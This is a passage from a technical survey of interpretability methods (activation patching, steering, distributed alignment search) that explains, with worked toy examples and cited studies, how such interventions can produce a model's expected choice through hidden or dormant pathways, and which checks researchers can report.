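| Prompt says "stimulation" | 5 | −4 |

Here, changing the reasoning shifts the logit difference by 9 and changing the instruction shifts it by 1, so the instruction acts almost entirely through the reasoning text. If a model returned to the instruction before answering, changing the instruction would have the larger effect. Researchers should measure the choice both immediately after the transplanted text and after the model has finished reasoning, since the grid-world and puzzle experiments suggest that the two results can differ.

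### When a represented quantity has the opposite effect

A model can also use what it represents but respond in the wrong direction. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a correct answer and let them consult an expert, with a stated deduction for waiting. When the deduction was 1.5 points, consulting the expert scored −0.5 at best, while answering alone could not score below 0. All seven models in the main experiment still asked for help, in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. In separate tests they identified the stated deduction at least 97.4% of the time, so they had not simply misread the number.

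Raising the stated cost from 0 to 0.1 points made Qwen3-4B ask for help 5.0 percentage points more often on a set of science questions. You et al. then patched activations between versions of the same question, either at the number stating the cost or at the end of the prompt, and subtracted the effect of random changes of the same size. They made 36 such comparisons across three models, covering changes in the cost and in its wording. In 18 of them, patching in both directions shifted the preference for asking in the same direction as the corresponding prompt change had in earlier tests.

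In Qwen3-4B, patching at both positions reproduced the effect of introducing a cost. The activations therefore carried something about the cost that influenced the choice, but in the wrong way, since a cost should discourage asking. The equivalent failure for a value would be an instruction to act on security that influences the decision by making the less secure job more attractive. A removal test would show that the model depends on the value's direction, but only a check on which option the value favours would reveal the problem.

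The effect of a direction can also reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that predicted whether the model would answer "yes" or "no" to factual questions. With no earlier conversation, steering along it made "yes" more likely. After they replayed a conversation in which the model had endorsed the spiritual power of chakras and described itself as a god, the same steering made "no" more likely on questions about chakras. After a conversation about machine consciousness, it still made "yes" more likely on questions about that topic.

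Directions that separate right from wrong answers can flip too. Lampinen and colleagues fitted one direction to factual questions and another to ethical ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers, wrong answers fell where right ones had been. The factual direction still flipped on questions about chakras or consciousness after the longer conversations, even when they had included opposite-day prompts in fitting it. These directions concern judgements of fact and ethics, and nobody has shown that a direction for an instructed value behaves the same way.

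Averaging over conversations could hide the effect of removing a direction. Suppose that removing a direction for security lowers the logit difference in favour of staying by 2 in half the conversations and raises it by 2 in the other half. The average change is 0, although every choice depends on the direction. Measuring the size of the change in each conversation, ignoring its sign, would reveal this dependence, provided that the change is larger than the one from removing a matched control direction.

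## Can an intervention produce the expected choice for the wrong reason?

Patching, steering and removal all replace a model's activations with ones it would not have computed in that run. Later layers may respond through components that stay inactive on every ordinary prompt. The model can then make the expected choice even though the instruction never affects the choice through those components.

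### A pathway that only the edit uses

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how an intervention can produce the expected choice for the wrong reason when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. For example, a component's activation might have only two numbers. The first differs between the two instructions, but later layers don't use it (a disconnected direction). The second is 0 under both instructions, but later layers would add it to the logit difference if it changed (a dormant direction).

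In the job example, suppose this activation is (2, 0) under "security" and (−2, 0) under "stimulation". The logit differences in favour of staying are still 3 and 1, because the instruction affects the choice through some other component. Copying the whole activation from the security run into the stimulation run gives (2, 0), and the logit difference stays at 1, as it should, because this component plays no part in the choice.

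Now patch only along the diagonal direction d = (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1:

patched activation = stimulation activation + [(security activation − stimulation activation) · d] d

The two activations differ by (4, 0), and the dot product of this difference with d is about 2.83. The patch therefore adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71), or about (2, 2), which turns (−2, 0) into (0, 2). The logit difference rises from 1 to 3. This recovers 100% of the instruction's effect, even though the component normally contributes nothing and neither instruction produces the patched activation. Patching either number alone would not have changed the logit difference. Patching along d changes it because the difference in the first number is used to change the second, which affects the output.

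Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences that described Mary and John going to a store and ended with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, then patched it between sentences that differed only in that order, which should make the model favour "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

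| What they patched | Multilayer perceptron, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the perceptron, most of the effect disappeared with the disconnected part, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (There, "disconnected" means the part that three attention heads central to the task don't read.)

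Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common in perceptrons. The last step of this perceptron turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions don't affect its output. They found an effective direction even after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers. They recommend patching the residual stream instead, because every update to a token position has to pass through it.

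Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues used, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They agree that this geometry will be common, but regard it as a fact about how networks represent information rather than an illusion. They also consider the evidence from real models weak. The perceptron direction changed GPT-2's answer in only about 4% of cases. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for other pairs. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a low rate of changed answers can still matter, because several components may contribute to each answer.

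Wu and colleagues also object that removing the disconnected part can make a correct explanation fail. Their example is a toy network with the hidden activation (x, 0, x), whose output is twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries x to the output, yet they calculate that its direction keeps only 20% of its effect without the disconnected part. But their calculation also shortens the direction. When rescaled to length 1, the remaining direction, (0, 0.89, 0.45), has the full effect. A misleading direction built from the first two numbers also passes the test, so this network can't show whether the test works.

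For instructed values, the −8% result matters more than the word "illusion" because it shows that changing an activation along one direction can influence an answer at a place where copying in the model's own whole activation does not.

### Harmless and harmful departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, measured how far edited activations lie from ordinary ones for three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping a learned part of an activation. All three produced activations outside the ordinary range.

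A departure is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. It is harmful (termed "pernicious") if it activates a hidden pathway and the researcher is making a claim about how the model normally works. The same departure may not matter if the researcher claims only that a direction can control the choice.

One of their examples resembles the way researchers build value vectors. A small network chooses class A if any of three units is active, and the third unit computes

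max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network has two A inputs, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and two B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The network's third unit is 0 for all four. Subtracting the average B input from the average A input gives the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this vector to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the third unit to 0.5. The network now chooses A solely because of a unit that no A input activates. Adding the same vector to the second B input also makes the network choose A, but through a unit that A inputs do use, so whether the same vector works for the right reason can depend on the input.

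An edit that looks harmless in one context can also change the output in another. Grant and colleagues trained swaps in a Llama-based model with an added penalty for activations unlike ordinary ones. This kept the swapped activations closer to ordinary ones without losing accuracy. They warn that this lowers the risk of using a hidden pathway but doesn't remove it.

### Learning which part to swap

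The search method behind the GPT-2 directions is distributed alignment search (DAS). For an instructed value, it would work like this:

1. The researcher proposes an intermediate variable, for example "which value the model is acting on".
2. For each pair of prompts, the researcher works out which option the model should choose if this variable took its value from the other prompt.
3. The method swaps part of the activation between the two runs. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts which part it swaps so as to minimise the average of −log P(predicted option).
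4. The researcher tests the learned part on new pairs. The share of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Swapping along one direction uses the formula from the two-number example. The training in step 3 rewards any direction that produces the predicted option, even if the model doesn't normally use that direction.

When a learned part of an activation has a larger effect than the whole activation, the intervention may be producing the expected choice for the wrong reason. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole activation shifts the logit difference by 2 and a learned part shifts it by 3, the rest must shift it by about −1. The learned part then has a larger effect because it leaves out something that normally shifts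 the logit difference in the opposite direction, so the larger effect doesn't show that the search has isolated the value more cleanly.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping one learned direction just before the output moved the verdict on a film review 3.0 times as far as replacing the entire input. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the input's total effect instead of maximising the probability of the predicted answer. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction passed the other tests but still had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

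Ordinary DAS can only rotate the activation before swapping part of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes this limit and proves that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activations and that, for any required output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Since the activation still contains all the information in the prompt, a flexible map can compute the answer itself and then output an activation that produces it.

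In practice, too, Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to reach 100% interchange accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary and John in language models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model, so the result doesn't make ordinary DAS uninformative. But in a value study with a flexible map, the map rather than the model might be computing which job is more secure.

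### Planting hidden pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which successful edits work for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting pathways of their own in four models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small and two sizes of Pythia (1.4B and 6.9B). Each added unit computes

max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later perceptron, u is a direction, and b is slightly above the highest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent until an edit pushes x beyond its usual range. To find out whether a successful edit depended on these pathways, Liu and Chen switched them off and checked whether the answer changed back.

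They ran 1,405,500 interventions, mostly on two grammatical tasks. One was choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and the other was choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". They tested only unmodified models on a third task, completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

Staying close to ordinary activations is not enough to show that an edit worked for the right reason. Two measures of how unusual an edited activation looks were poor at detecting successes that came through the wrong mechanism. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest ordinary activation and the distance from the local pattern of ordinary activations did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Neither exceeded 0.62 on the other grammatical task. Edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to look more normal than genuine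 successes. Liu and Chen suggest that the pathways let small edits change the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger ones.

Their alternative looks at what happens after the edit. It reruns the edited model while keeping each later perceptron neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then calculates

score = loss of logit difference / typical logit difference on ordinary prompts

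Suppose an edit produces a logit difference of 3 in favour of staying, the restriction lowers it to 0.5, and the typical size is 2. The score is the drop divided by the typical size, 2.5 / 2 = 1.25, so the choice depends heavily on unusual activity.

When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, this test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. That success was partly guaranteed, because the restriction nearly switches off some of the pathways. In a harder version, each of 128 neurons stayed within its own range and only their combination was unusual, and the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Fitting the activity to similar ordinary examples beforehand raised the AUROC to 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but it remained at chance (0.48) for pronouns in Qwen.

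When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways, DAS often used those pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference. It excludes the harder version.

| Model | Pronouns | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

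These shares show what the search does when a convenient hidden pathway exists, but they don't measure how often such pathways exist. To estimate that, Liu and Chen applied the downstream test to unmodified models and counted a success as suspect if its score exceeded 1. In any model, at most 0.8% of the successes from standard edits were suspect, and none of those from swapping the whole activation were.

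The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B, which could not use the direction that ordinary DAS had found or the one to four directions along which activations vary most. For the choice between "is" and "are", 30% to 32% of its successes were suspect (47 of 155 and 49 of 154), as were 12% to 14% for pronouns. In Pythia-6.9B, the same kind of search, excluding one direction of greatest variation, had 2,232 successes across all three tasks, and none were suspect. Liu and Chen call the Qwen cases candidates because an unmodified model has no planted pathway to switch off.

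The low rates elsewhere are only partly reassuring. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successes that used the wrong mechanism when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The test also covers only perceptron neurons at the last position. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions inside the network produce their inflated effects mostly through attention, which this test does not restrict.

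### Which value experiments are most exposed?

Both of Liu and Chen's main tasks have one-word answers that depend on grammar or gender. Choosing between two jobs requires the model to combine an instruction with a situation, and may involve many more components. Liu and Chen tested only one instruction-tuned model, a small Qwen2.5, briefly and without its chat format. Their rates therefore don't transfer to instructed values, but the differences between methods still suggest where to be careful.

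Steering at high strength can produce the expected choice for the wrong reason because it can overshoot, and Han and colleagues added their value vectors at four times their original length. Liu and Chen planted pathways designed to respond to overshooting. When they swapped a direction learned from the unmodified model at up to four times its normal strength, those pathways dominated 31% to 77% of the successes on pronouns. In unmodified models, however, at most 0.2% of successes were suspect when they added up to five times the difference between two averages.

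Learned subspaces carry a different risk, that training can select a hidden pathway even if the edit is small. Edited autoencoder features are harder to assess. In the altruism study, each copied feature value came from a real prompt, but its combination with the remaining features did not come from one. This resembles the harder planted pathways, where each neuron looked normal and the downstream test often failed.

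Swapping a whole activation between two natural prompts is less risky, because the model computed that activation for a real instruction. But if the patch changes only the last position, earlier positions still carry "stimulation" while the last one carries "security", a combination that might not arise from any single prompt.

### Results that vary between models

An intervention that works for the right reason in one model may not work in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods, function vectors and the similar task vectors, patch a vector into the model in place of worked examples in the prompt. Their success varied widely between models, and many models showed no improvement.

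The third method tries to favour factual answers by comparing the model's predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one. Its developers had reported results only for the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues found that it raised Llama 7B's accuracy on a test of truthfulness from 26% to 32%. With the best settings for each of nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse.

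None of these tests involved values, and a failure in one model doesn't show that a success in another came through the wrong pathway. But such failures limit what a single-model study like the altruism experiment can establish about language models in general.

A study that claims an instructed value normally works through a particular internal state should report these checks:

- **The whole activation.** Patch it at the same place as any learned direction or selected features. If the part has a much larger effect than the whole, the excess needs an explanation.
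- **The disconnected part.** For a direction inside a perceptron, remove whatever the next step ignores, restore the direction to length 1 and repeat the patch.
- **The size of the edit.** Compare it with how far the instruction itself moves the activation, and show the choice at several strengths, including that natural distance.
- **Later activity.** Keep later components within their ordinary range and measure how much of the effect remains. A planted pathway in the same model can show what this test would miss.
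- **The search.** Train on some situations and wordings and test on others. Run the same search on a model with random weights, where a high score would show that the search can produce the answer by itself.
- **Other models.** Repeat the experiment in several model families and report the ones in which it fails.
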